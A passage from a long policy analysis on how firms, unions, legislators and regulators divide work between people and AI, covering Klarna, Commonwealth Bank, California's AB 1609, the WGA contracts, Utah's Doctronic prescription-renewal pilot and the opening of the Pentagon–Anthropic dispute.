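If "a few thousand" in that count means 2,000 to 3,000 people, the chatbot was doing between a fifth and a little under a third of the combined work, measured in staff, which is well below the two-thirds figure. Contractors may have had duties besides chat, but the gap suggests that the chatbot mainly took the short, easy conversations. Siemiatkowski similarly says that AI often handles basic tasks such as checking a payment better than people do, while customers with complex problems are happier with a skilled agent. This is roughly the split that the deferral rule recommends, although Klarna seems to have reached it by cutting too far first. The models behind the 2024 chatbot are long out of date, so the line between basic and complex has probably moved since.

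By November 2025 Klarna was claiming the work of 853 agents and savings of about $60 million, as CXM's *AI-Powered Bank Klarna Shows off the Power of Intelligence* (2025) reports. In its results for the end of that year, Klarna (2026) credited technology and talent for a 49% fall in headcount since 2022, while revenue had roughly doubled. Siemiatkowski had put the share of staff who leave each year at about 20%. A company that loses a fifth of its employees every year and replaces none of them shrinks by 49% in three years:

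$$1 - 0.8^{3} = 0.488$$

The fall in headcount is thus about what a long hiring freeze alone would produce. AI may well explain how Klarna could grow without replacing people who left, but Klarna had also outsourced more of its operations, and the headcount excludes contractors.

Klarna has since opened a waiting list for an AI personal assistant that shops, returns goods and books restaurants for customers through WhatsApp and iMessage, according to its 17 November press release, *From returns to restaurant bookings* (2026).

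### Commonwealth Bank's voice bot

Commonwealth Bank had less evidence than Klarna and had to defend it to a union. In July 2025 the bank told the Finance Sector Union that it would cut 90 jobs, including 45 that it planned to replace with a voice bot on its customer enquiry line, according to American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*. The bank's main evidence was that the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week.

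Union members who worked on the phones disagreed, saying that calls were rising, that the bank was offering overtime and that team leaders had to answer calls. In August the union took the bank to Australia's workplace tribunal and accused it of not being open about call volumes, according to Bloomberg's *Commonwealth Bank Reverses Job Cuts Decision Over AI Chatbots*. The bank reversed the job cuts later that month.

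Both sides could have been right about the calls, since a bot can take 2,000 calls a week while the total rises by more than that. But 2,000 calls a week was too few to justify cutting 45 jobs. Spread over 45 full-time employees, it is about nine calls each per working day. Unless a typical call lasted most of an hour, the bot was doing the work of far fewer than 45 people. If each agent handled 40 calls a day, it was doing the work of ten. The bank may have cut the jobs based on a forecast that the bot would take more calls later.

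HRD's *CBA reverses AI-triggered employee layoffs* quotes the bank as saying that it had not considered "all relevant business considerations" and that the 45 roles "were not redundant". The bank apologised and let the employees choose between keeping their jobs, moving to another role at the bank and leaving. The wording matters because Australian law treats a redundancy as genuine only if the employer no longer needs anyone to do the job. Evidence of overtime and rising calls was therefore central to whether the redundancies were genuine. If the bot had done the work, the union would have had a much weaker case under the same law.

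The bank kept its authority to divide the work, and the union's success depended on facts that its members could observe at work. Klarna's contractors were in a weaker position because they worked for other companies. The bank's reversal came too late to prevent some of the harm to its employees. Julia Angrisano, the union's national secretary, said in The Nightly's *Commonwealth Bank backflips on decision to replace 45 call centre jobs* that the workers had spent weeks not knowing whether they could pay their bills.

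### How firms assign decisions to AI

Some companies have a more orderly method. *Designing Decision Rights for AI*, a 2026 briefing from MIT CISR, a business research centre, draws on about 30 interviews with 27 executives at nine companies. It sorts decisions by ambiguity (how far data alone can settle them) and by risk (how serious a mistake would be). The examples come from One NZ, a New Zealand telecoms company with more than fifty AI agents.

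| | Low risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Low ambiguity** | AI does the work and a person watches for patterns (grouping customers for marketing) | AI acts within set limits and people handle exceptions (upgrading a customer's plan) |
| **High ambiguity** | AI proposes and staff choose (ideas for a campaign) | Executives decide with the help of AI analysis (balancing network demand and capacity) |

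One NZ's leaders decided that the company must never give a customer a wrong price, and used this limit to work out which steps need a person. The company tries each agent on a small group before extending it. It also names a business owner who answers for each agent's results. The chief financial officer, for instance, owned an agent that reconciles accounts.

A trial of this kind at Commonwealth Bank might have revealed the rising calls before anyone lost a job. Naming an owner also solves part of the accountability problem at the router firm, where whichever employee had clicked "approve" could be held responsible for a complaint. But the method counts only financial, operational or reputational damage to the company as risk, so it ignores a customer's wasted afternoon or an employee's lost job unless that also hurts the company. The interviewees were all executives, and the centre's member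 companies pay for its research, so the briefing is better evidence of how managers think about dividing work between people and AI than of how that division works for anyone else.

*A Human-in-Control Model* (Afiouni and Pinsonneault, 2026) offers a theory of how workers keep a sense of personal control when their workplace encourages or limits delegation to AI. In this theory, how they do so depends on whether their own wish to delegate matches what the workplace allows. When the two clash, workers combine what psychologists call primary control (changing the situation) and secondary control (adjusting themselves to it). A bank employee who reports rising call numbers to her union is attempting primary control, while a colleague who decides that the bot at least spares her the dull calls is using secondary control.

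The theory also counts it as a loss when people want to delegate to AI but are not allowed to. This usefully corrects the common picture in which management pushes AI and staff resist. Surveys find that many workers would like to share tasks with AI, but wanting or not wanting to do so does not give an employee the power to change the arrangement.

### The right to reach a person

Customers usually have even less influence than staff over whether a person or a machine serves them. They can ask for a person or take their business elsewhere. Klarna's promise of a human is voluntary. The title of Davis (2025), *Klarna CEO says company will use humans to offer VIP customer service*, indicates that by June 2025 Siemiatkowski was presenting human contact as a VIP service. A court may hold a firm to what its chatbot told a customer, but that doesn't give the customer access to a person.

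California has turned the promise into a legal duty for large companies. Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur introduced the bill, AB 1609, in January 2026. *Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur Introduces "Right to Human Customer Service" Act* (2026), from his office, names a district of the Communications Workers of America, a union, as the sponsor. The right to reach a person helps customers and also protects the jobs of the people who answer, so the union had two reasons to support the bill. *AB 1609 (Zbur)* (2026), the analysis for the California Senate Judiciary Committee, says that chatbots have become common "and everybody hates them".

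A California bill on AI customer service chatbots would originally have given companies five minutes to connect a customer to a person. Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026), testimony from a free-market think tank, called this limit too rigid. CalChamber (2026), writing for a coalition of businesses, still opposed a later version, arguing that it would cost companies a lot and might make service worse and more expensive. Lawmakers loosened the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 28 September. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

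GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026) reproduces the final text. The law applies to businesses with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. When a customer asks for a person during business hours, they must make a "good faith effort" to connect her to one within 15 minutes or give her an appointment within one business day. They must also try to keep her total waiting time under an hour, and may not pass off a chatbot as a human. Hospitals and credit reporting agencies are among the exceptions.

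The duty is fairly weak. "Commercially reasonable" standards designed to achieve compliance count as a good faith effort. Only public prosecutors can bring a case, and the penalty is at most $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. The law also doesn't require that the human agent have the power to decide anything. If the AI has refused a refund, an agent who can only repeat the refusal would satisfy the law. Whether the customer can get a second decision depends on the powers the company gives its agents.

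Other laws and proposals are narrower or unfinished:

- California's AB 578, in force since January 2026, requires food delivery platforms to provide a person when automation can't resolve a problem, according to Contact Center Pipeline's *Automation, Refunds, and Rights to a Human*.
- The Keep Call Centers in America Act, a bill in the US Congress, would make companies disclose where their agents are and tell customers of overseas agents that they have a right to a transfer. Contact Center Pipeline (2026) still listed it as a proposal in May.
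- The EU has no general right to a person. Inside Privacy's *Digital Fairness Act Series* explains that existing rules already stop firms from offering a chatbot as the only means of contact. The European Commission has identified the missing right as a gap, and a planned Digital Fairness Act might fill it.

The router firm's Polish customer can therefore expect a telephone number, but she has no general right to have a person answer her call.

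Two days after AB 1609, Newsom announced a set of workplace laws. *Newsom Signs First-in-the-Nation AI Worker and Consumer Protections* (2026) reports that employers may not rely on AI alone to discipline or dismiss someone, and must disclose when an AI system causes a mass layoff, relocation or termination. (The EU's AI Act has its own duties to inform workers.) Under the California laws, employers still decide what the AI does. A company that shrinks as Klarna did, by not replacing people who leave, would probably have no layoff to disclose. For the legal profession, California went further and divided the work itself, by barring lawyers from handing core legal work such as drafting briefs to AI.

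### What the screenwriters won in 2023

The Writers Guild of America, the screenwriters' union, negotiates one contract with the major Hollywood studios and streaming companies. The guild went on strike in May 2023, and writers could return to work on 27 September, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2023). The new contract contained the guild's first rules on generative AI.

The most important of these concerns what counts as written material. In the contract, scripts, outlines and similar texts count as "literary material", and a writer's pay and screen credit depend on who wrote them. Only a person can be a writer, so AI-generated text is not literary material. Suppose a studio has a model produce a screenplay and then hires a writer to repair it. If a person had written the first version, the studio could pay the new writer the lower rate for a rewrite and might divide the credit. Because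 a model generated it, the studio has to pay and credit her as the first writer. The studio may still generate the draft, but it has much less financial reason to do so.

The contract also settles who decides whether a writer uses AI. The company may not require her to use a tool such as ChatGPT for her writing, but she may use AI only if the company consents and she follows its policies. Some writers will therefore fall into Afiouni and Pinsonneault's neglected group, people who would like to delegate but are not allowed to.

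Studios must also disclose whether any material they give a writer was generated by AI or includes AI-generated text. The two sides did not agree on whether studios may train AI on writers' scripts, and the guild kept the right to argue that such training is prohibited.

Call centre staff had nothing comparable. The Australian union could contest whether 45 jobs were still necessary, but not whether the bank could use a bot to answer the phone. Screenwriters were in an unusually strong position because one union covers most of the people who write for the studios, and they could stop work for nearly five months. Studios also need new scripts from writers whose names they want on them, whereas few customers know or care who answers at a call centre.

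### What changed in 2026

AP's *Screenwriters union reaches four-year tentative agreement with Hollywood studios* reports that the next negotiations produced a deal after about three weeks, without a strike. According to the Writers Guild of America's *Summary of the 2026 WGA MBA*, the contract keeps all the AI protections from 2023 and adds one. A company that licenses writers' work to train a commercial generative AI system must notify the guild in writing. The guild can then request a discussion about the licence, including any payment for writers.

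This gives the guild information and a meeting, but no power to refuse the licence and no guaranteed share of the money. The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* found the summary fairly light on AI, which seems right. The guild's main concern was its health fund, which had run short as jobs declined and medical costs rose. The deal is expected to bring the fund at least $321 million in additional contributions. Bargaining gives workers a say over AI, but they have to weigh AI terms against everything else they want from the same employer.

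The contract runs until 1 May 2030, and until then a studio can't change its terms for writers on its own. This is an advantage of bargaining. Users of Claude Code had no such protection when Anthropic loosened the tool's approval rules several times within a few months, and they had to find out and react. But the contract also binds the guild. If studios find a profitable use of AI in 2027 that the negotiators did not foresee, the guild may have to wait three years to bargain over it from a position of strength.

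### Breaches that are hard to see

A writer who receives a weak outline from a studio can't tell from the text whether a tired executive or a model wrote it, and software that claims to detect AI text makes too many mistakes to settle a dispute. The rules differ a good deal in how easily anyone could discover a breach:

| Breach | Who would know | What could prove it |
|---|---|---|
| A studio requires a writer to use AI | The writer | Messages, her own testimony |
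| A studio passes on AI text without disclosing it | Whoever generated it | Chat logs, file histories |
| A writer uses AI without consent | The writer | Chat logs, file histories |
| A studio licenses scripts for AI training without notice | The studio and the AI company | The licence, records of payment |

The ban on compulsory use looks the easiest to enforce, because the writer always knows when a studio breaks it. She may still keep quiet if she hopes for more work from the same studio. A studio could also set a deadline that nobody could meet without AI, and never mention AI. The duty to disclose is much weaker, since it relies on the studio, which has a reason to hide the facts. The new notice rule also relies on the studio, but a licence is harder to hide because it involves a contract, a payment and a second company.

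The guild can take a dispute to arbitration, and the 2026 contract adds five arbitrators in Los Angeles, replacing four removed from the panel, and five in New York. Arbitrators can only help once somebody suspects a violation and has some evidence. The contract also funds audits of residuals, the payments writers receive when a studio reuses their work. The guild's summary lists no such audit for AI use, although the 2023 terms let the guild call regular meetings with each company about its use of generative AI. Auditing chat logs and draft histories for a sample of projects would test compliance with the disclosure rule far better than a meeting, but studios would resist opening those files, and writers might not want theirs opened either.

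When the 2026 contract was ratified, Tom Fontana, president of the guild's eastern branch, promised to enforce it and to "monitor the industry trends around streaming and AI", according to the Writers Guild of America. The guild's summary doesn't include the number of disclosures or disputes under the 2023 rules. This could mean that studios comply, rarely use AI for scripts, or use it without anyone noticing.

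The rule on literary material should hold up best, because a studio gains little by keeping quiet about an AI draft. To pay the lower rate for a rewrite, it would have to present the draft as a person's work and name its supposed author. That is riskier than saying nothing, because the supposed author would have to go along with the lie and might later claim credit or money. Residuals can also continue for years after a film or series appears, so a writer who discovers the truth late could still have money to recover.

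## Utah: a state lets AI renew prescriptions

In the United States, only licensed professionals may prescribe medicine, so doctors started with stronger protection than Hollywood's screenwriters, who had to strike to limit what studios could hand to AI. In January 2026, Utah suspended its version of that rule for one company, Doctronic, so that the company's AI could renew prescriptions for about 190 drugs. Doctors check every renewal at first and are supposed to check fewer as the trial goes on. State officials arranged this by contract, without a new law, and the state's medical licensing board learned of it from the news.

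### The sandbox

In a regulatory sandbox, a government suspends particular rules for one company for a limited time to find out how a new product works. In 2024, Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy with this power. Its director, Zach Boyd, says in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* that the office accepts products that have no good path under current law because the law is ambiguous or forbids them. Two other companies, ElizaChat and Dentacor, have used the same framework, according to JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process*.

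*Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026) sets out Doctronic's terms. Despite the title, this is the final version, which the AI office, the company and the state's Division of Professional Licensing signed in October 2025. The division, which enforces the licensing laws, promised not to act against Doctronic for letting AI authorise renewals. The agreement also waives some telehealth rules, including the duty to keep a medical record for each patient and give the patient access to it. Patients can still sue, and privacy law still applies. The office can amend the plan in writing or end the agreement at any time, for any reason.

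The agreement lasts 12 months from its last signature on 24 October 2025 and can be extended once, by up to 12 months. The original term therefore ended less than ten months after the launch. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) described the service as still open on 19 November, so the office has presumably extended the agreement.

In its application, Doctronic cited a study of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits, in which its AI's first diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. Doctronic's two founders co-wrote the study. Diagnosing a new complaint also differs from deciding whether a patient should stay on a drug, so most of the evidence about renewals would have to come from the pilot itself.

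### One request

Suppose a woman in rural Utah takes apixaban, a blood thinner, and has no refills left. Under the agreement, her request goes through these steps:

1. She creates a free account, and an outside identity service confirms who she is.
2. She photographs her pill bottle or an old label. The AI reads it and checks that the name is hers. If it can't, it turns her away and gives her an address for technical support.
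3. The AI looks her up in Surescripts, a network with records of the drugs that pharmacies have dispensed. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, it passes the case to a doctor.
4. The AI asks what the drug is for, whether it works, and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and laboratory tests.
5. If her answers fit the clinical guidelines, the AI approves a supply for 30, 60 or 90 days and the prescription goes to her pharmacy. If they raise a safety concern or conflict with other information, a doctor licensed in Utah decides.

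She pays $4 and can ask for a doctor at any point. The pharmacist sees that the renewal came from an AI and can refer it to one of Doctronic's doctors. The AI may not change her dose or start her on a new drug, and after a limited number of renewals she has to see a clinician.

The list of eligible drugs includes vitamin C, melatonin, antidepressants, contraceptives and diabetes drugs other than insulin, such as metformin. It excludes controlled substances and injections. The original list had 192 drugs, according to JD Supra.

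The fourth step depends heavily on what the patient knows and thinks to mention. If a hospital found last month that she had a stomach ulcer, apixaban may now be dangerous for her. Surescripts records which drugs she has received but not her diagnoses, so the AI may learn of the ulcer only if she mentions it.

### How the doctors' review shrinks

Doctronic's plan, which is part of the agreement, has three phases:

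| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every renewal, before the pharmacy receives it |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month, and escalated cases again every quarter |

Doctors decide escalated cases in every phase. For other cases, on the five-role scale of autonomy, a doctor starts as an approver and ends up closer to an observer who sees a sample of them.

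The first threshold in the signed agreement is 250 patients in total, because the text refers to "the first 250 patients" and does not divide them by drug. Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, reads it the same way in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, by the law firm Dinsmore, instead puts the threshold at 250 renewals for each class of drug, and Nonalgorithmic also applies it to each group of medicines. The office may have changed the number since the agreement was signed.

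The list has at least nine classes of drug, so a threshold of 250 for each class would require doctors to approve at least 2,250 renewals beforehand. Under a single threshold of 250 patients, with about 190 drugs on the list, even two renewals per patient would give an average of fewer than three reviewed renewals per drug. Doctors might review dozens of renewals for common blood pressure pills and none for a rarely used drug before the AI started renewing both by itself.

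A clean record over 250 patients would also leave room for a fairly high rate of serious errors. If the true rate per patient is *p*, the chance of seeing none among *n* patients is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the usual upper limit:

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 250 patients, the limit is 1.2%, or 12 serious errors per 1,000 patients. For all 1,250 patients in the first two phases, it is about 0.24%. Both figures assume that the reviewing doctors recognise every serious error they see.

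In phase three, reviewers find a recurring mistake only if it turns up in the sample. With a share *r* of renewals reviewed, the chance of catching at least one of *k* similar mistakes is

$$1-(1-r)^k$$

If reviewers check 5% of renewals, the AI would have to make the same mistake 14 times before they had an even chance of seeing it. At 10%, it would take seven. A sample can reveal a problem with a common drug, but it does little for a patient whose renewal was wrong. Even the full review in phase two may come too late for some patients, because the agreement sets no deadline for it. State officials later told the licensing board that the review would happen soon after the AI issued the prescription.

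The agreement requires Doctronic to report specific measures, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no pass mark for moving to the next phase. It also refers to "predetermined safety thresholds" for escalation without giving their values. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. Moving those thresholds would shift cases from doctors to the AI within a single phase. The office must approve amendments to the plan, but the agreement doesn't make clear whether such tuning counts as one.

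### Why agreement is both 91% and 97%

The state released data from the first five months, which TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* and Fierce Healthcare both report. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. Per 1,000 cases, the published percentages work out as follows:

| What happened | Cases |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal and the first doctor agreed | 655 |
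| AI recommended renewal and only the second doctor agreed | 43 |
| AI recommended renewal and neither doctor agreed | 22 |
| AI escalated and the doctor thought this appropriate | 193 |
| AI escalated and the doctor thought this overly cautious | 87 |

The first doctor agreed with 91% of the AI's recommendations to renew. For the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second doctor then reviewed the case. At least one of the two doctors accepted 97% of the recommendations.

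The 91% figure is fairer. Second doctors reviewed only the cases that a first doctor had questioned, so their opinions could only raise the score. If they had also reviewed the cases that the first doctor accepted, and had independently questioned 9% of those, both doctors would have agreed with the AI in only 83% of cases. However, a doctor who asks for a test result has not necessarily found a bad renewal.

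A more serious limitation of both percentages is that Doctronic's own doctors reviewed the renewals, and they relied on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about the hospital stay, the doctor may not have known about it either. Automation bias produces errors of omission in this setting. The doctors did at least question a larger share of renewals than the 3% of approval prompts that Claude Code's users turn down. Adding a few deliberately wrong recommendations, like the planted command in Anthropic's experiment, would show how closely the doctors read.

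Doctors judged 69% of the AI's escalations appropriate and 31% overly cautious. If the AI had approved all of that 31% itself, it would have approved about 81% of cases instead of 72%. The AI office welcomed the caution and wrote that it was in no hurry to reduce it.

### Fewer than 600 of 2,317

Later figures look much less impressive. The Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained Doctronic's reports to the state and published them with the radio station KUER on 22 October. According to Nonalgorithmic, patients made 2,317 refill requests from January to September, and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them.

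That is at most 26%, compared with the 72% that the AI recommended for renewal in the earlier data. The two percentages probably measure different things. Many people may have dropped out at the identity check, asked for a drug not on the list or failed to finish the questions, and the 72% may cover only cases where the AI reached a decision. Either way, completing a quarter of requests relieves doctors of less work than completing three quarters would, and somebody still has to deal with the patients the system turns away.

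Doctronic has publicly claimed 97% agreement with doctors and no adverse events. The state has now begun its own review with ten volunteer clinicians instead of an official auditor. Outside clinicians are an improvement on the company's own staff, but volunteers have limited time. The state's AI office should probably pay for the review if it wants to know whether doctors can safely stop checking the renewals.

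Thirteen of the reviewed renewals raised safety concerns, and in each of them both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI. If reviewers had looked at all of the nearly 600 completed renewals, 13 would be a little over 2%. That is close to the 3% of recommendations that neither doctor accepted in the five-month data, so the two figures may describe the same kind of case. A safety concern does not mean that a patient was injured, and after about three months the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported on its page about the pilot, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that it knew of no serious incidents. Doctronic had rated the disagreements up to then as minor to moderate risk at most. An outside firm that tried to misuse the system had found potential weaknesses, but the office thought typical users were unlikely to be harmed.

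Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in phase one about seven months after its launch, so doctors had authorised all the renewals. Doctronic had expected to move soon to fully automated refills. Whether the pilot had passed 250 patients depends on who counts as a patient "processed through the system". The 2,317 requests almost certainly came from more than 250 people, since 250 people would have had to make more than nine each on average. But fewer than 600 renewals were completed, and Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other founder, says many patients return immediately for a second or third drug, so those renewals could have come from fewer than 250 people.

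### The licensing board's objection

Perrone (2026) reports in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that the head of Utah's medical licensing board and his colleagues learned of the program from news of its launch. In its proposal, Doctronic had described the pilot as a chance for the state medical board to learn and had promised to share results with the board.

In a letter on 20 April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the program. They argued that each refill requires a fresh clinical decision, because a doctor has to consider the dose, side effects and new drug interactions. Patients who renew without this may stay on an unsuitable treatment for months or years. They also thought that people with medical backgrounds should review such programs before they start, and accused the state of letting "AI or other financial motivations"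 override patient safety.

The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), Boyd and the director of the licensing division wrote that medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before its launch and that the state had no financial interest in it. They saw no need to suspend a program in which a doctor still reviewed every refill. They also reminded the board that its role was advisory, and objected in a footnote that the board had acted outside a public meeting.

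The state seems to be right about the law. The legislature gave the AI office its power, and the division that enforces the licensing rules agreed to the waiver. The board only advises that division. Perrone reports that five AI specialists, none of them doctors, oversee the program. This is compatible with the state's claim to have consulted medical experts, because doctors gave advice and other people decided whether to follow it.

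The answer about safety is weaker. A doctor's review of every refill is a good reason not to be alarmed by phase one, but the board objected to a system that would later work without that review. The American College of Physicians (ACP) made the same distinction in a letter to the board's chair and opposed renewals without a physician's review at the time.

The federal government has so far left the matter to Utah. According to AP's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, although it even decides what CT triage software may do. Utah cannot waive federal law, and the agreement makes Doctronic responsible for any federal permission it needs. States license doctors and the FDA regulates devices, so software that does a doctor's work could plausibly fall under either. Senator Kirk Cullimore, who sponsored the sandbox law, invokes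 the principle of "doctor, not device" in the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*. He means that automation should support people and not replace them, which describes phase one better than phase three.

### Are ordinary renewals any better?

Supporters of the pilot mainly argue that patients go without medicine while they wait for a doctor. Medical Economics (2026) quotes Doctronic's example of someone who runs out of blood pressure pills, can't get an appointment for three weeks and so risks a stroke or heart attack. According to the company's application, all but five of Utah's counties have too few primary care doctors in at least part of the county. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy adds in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated 6 May, that about 22% of adults in the state have no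 primary care provider.

The office also cites an estimate that failure to take prescribed medicine is associated with 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. Only some of those deaths are related to renewals. People also skip drugs because of side effects or forgetfulness, which faster renewals can't fix. Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to friction in getting a prescription, but he includes patients who can't afford the drug. The access argument is still good for patients who have no doctor and have taken the same pill for years. But so far it rests on what the pilot might achieve, because after three months the office had only anecdotes about benefits, such as service in several languages and at night, and had scheduled most of the relevant measurements for later phases.

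The memo argues, more boldly, that conventional renewals often get little review. A covering clinician may work through a queue of refill requests without looking closely at recent tests. Telehealth companies renew drugs for patients whose records they have never seen. Pharmacists in most states, including Utah, can supply an emergency refill from the dispensing record alone. The office argues that if Utah required Doctronic to obtain full medical records, it would hold the AI to a higher standard than several existing services.

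It makes sense to compare the AI with what patients would otherwise get, which may be a hurried doctor or no doctor. But the office has little evidence about how hurried doctors are, and it concedes that national data on the depth of review are limited. It also concedes that the comparison is incomplete. A pharmacist may know the patient, an emergency doctor can examine her, and past records matter most in long-term treatment. A clinician working through a queue of requests can also open the patient's chart when something looks odd. Jaiswal and colleagues, writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in August, noted that no public information showed that Doctronic's system could see test results or doctors' notes. They wrote, in a sentence that Nonalgorithmic quotes, that rules cannot escalate a case based on data the system does not see.

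The office considered requiring medical records, encouraging patients to provide them, or leaving the pilot as it was, and it recommended encouragement. Doctronic would ask patients on their first or second visit to share their records or have a free video appointment, and would note why anyone refused. One reason the office gave was that the drug list already excluded the medicines for which records matter most. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the memo, which mentions kidney tests for metformin and liver tests for statins. Metformin and statins are on the list, as is levothyroxine, a thyroid drug that also needs blood tests.

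The memo went on to tighten the rules for several risky drugs, partly in response to members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards. The office proposed to:

- remove flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, and others of its kind
- question patients on blood thinners about bleeding, new painkillers and planned procedures before each refill, with any "yes" going to a doctor
- limit the first supply of a blood thinner to 30 days and require a doctor's visit at about 90 days, with current laboratory results on file
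- forbid automatic renewal of short courses of steroids

These rules would better protect the woman with the ulcer, who would have to answer direct questions about signs of bleeding and see a doctor within about three months. The board's chair, Alan Smith, had used blood thinners as an example of the danger, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The state refused to suspend the program but, about two weeks later, proposed changes that answered some of the doctors' criticisms, which it could have heard before the launch if it had asked.

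The two sides have since formed a joint working group. In *Healthcare AI*, an undated State of Utah presentation to the board, the office reports that it has removed one drug and started an independent evaluation. It also asks the board to help assess about 40 proposals for new pilots. Board members can now influence a pilot before it starts, although the office still decides.

### Who answers for a wrong renewal

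When a doctor renews a drug wrongly, the patient can complain about a named person with a licence, a licensing board and an insurer. Jaiswal and colleagues contrast this with the five parties to an automated renewal:

| Party | Part in the renewal | Why it may not answer for a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | Runs the AI and must monitor it | Its terms of service disclaim liability |
| Doctor | Approves renewals in phase one, and may later only be the named prescriber | May never have seen the patient's case |
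| State | Suspends the rules and can end the pilot | Doctronic must cover claims against the AI office and the division |
| Pharmacist | Dispenses the drug and can refer the renewal to a doctor | May not know about new diagnoses or test results |
| Patient | Answers the questions and accepts the terms | May not know which facts matter |

The division will not discipline one of Doctronic's doctors merely for being the named prescriber on AI renewals, as long as the doctor has no direct contact with the patient or another health care provider. This is fair to someone whose name appears on a decision that software made, but a doctor who calls the patient to check a worrying answer seems to fall outside the exemption. The exemption also does not prevent lawsuits.

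Doctronic's terms went much further to protect the company. The AI office found that the terms disclaimed liability for malpractice, denied any doctor–patient relationship and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was more. At $4 a renewal, a patient would need more than 50 renewals in six months for the cap to exceed $200. The office objected that Doctronic was in practice exercising the clinical judgement for which doctors face malpractice claims. It proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals under the pilot.

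The office's presentation lists updated terms among the improvements. But at the end of August, Jaiswal and colleagues still described terms that denied the relationship, capped damages and required individual arbitration, which keeps disputes out of court. They may have read an older version. If they read the current one, the right to sue that the agreement preserves offers much less protection than it appears to.

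Doctronic carries what it calls a first-of-its-kind malpractice policy for AI, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*. The policy helps an injured patient only if she can show that the company is liable, and Mello points out that courts have not yet settled how liability works here, mostly because no one has brought them a case. The waiver on medical records could make her case harder to prove. Doctronic promises to log every decision the AI makes, but the agreement doesn't specify who may see the log.

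Sara Gerke and colleagues also discuss autonomous AI in patient care in a *New England Journal of Medicine* article. Public Citizen (2026) cites the article in a letter objecting to the pilot. Winship Cancer Institute's *Researchers explore legal and ethical questions raised by Utah AI prescription pilot*, which appears to summarise the article, reports that they see possible benefits in carefully defined settings but want careful oversight.

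In phase one, the woman with the ulcer could at least point to the doctor who approved her apixaban. In phase three there might be no such doctor, and the pharmacist and the state would both have relied on Doctronic's system. The company should then answer for the mistake, since it built the system, earns the fee and can adjust how readily the AI escalates. The agreement supports this because it makes Doctronic "fully responsible" for monitoring and operation. It would be odd to let the company disclaim that responsibility in terms that most patients accept without reading.

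### More pilots in October

Mello warned in March about "scope creep", where approving one use of AI soon leads to many more. By then Utah had moved towards a second renewal pilot, and it later let Legion Health's AI renew prescriptions for some psychiatric drugs. The state again argued that this would improve access, since up to 500,000 residents lack adequate mental health care.

On 5 October 2026 the state announced a larger group of pilots (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). They include prescription renewals, acne care and physical therapy for women who have recently given birth. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists Nolla and August AI alongside Doctronic and Legion. Two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on.

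In April, state officials reassured the licensing board that Doctronic's AI could not start new prescriptions. Less than six months later, Utah authorised an AI system to issue initial prescriptions for acne, the first such path under state regulation, according to KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026). Doctors must still review every case in the acne pilot. The new pilots have outside evaluators from the start, whereas Doctronic's began with no plan for an independent evaluation, according to Freeman Spogli Institute's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*.

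## The Pentagon and Anthropic: a dispute over who limits autonomous use

In the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the company wanted tighter limits on AI than the government did, unlike in Utah, where the state let a company's AI take over work that the law reserved for doctors. The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to permit two uses: mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The second concerns how an army divides work between soldiers and machines, because software could identify and attack a target without a person deciding on the attack. Two federal courts have since reached opposite results, and the Pentagon was still excluding Claude in late November 2026.

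### A contract with two exceptions

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). The Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work that it got through Anthropic's partners.

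Anthropic's usage policy, which lists forbidden uses, was looser for the Pentagon than for ordinary customers. By January 2026 it allowed the Pentagon to conduct offensive cyber operations and analyze foreign intelligence, but it had always prohibited the two uses now in dispute. The Pentagon did not treat these limits as a security risk at the time, and its security agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after vetting the company for 18 months.

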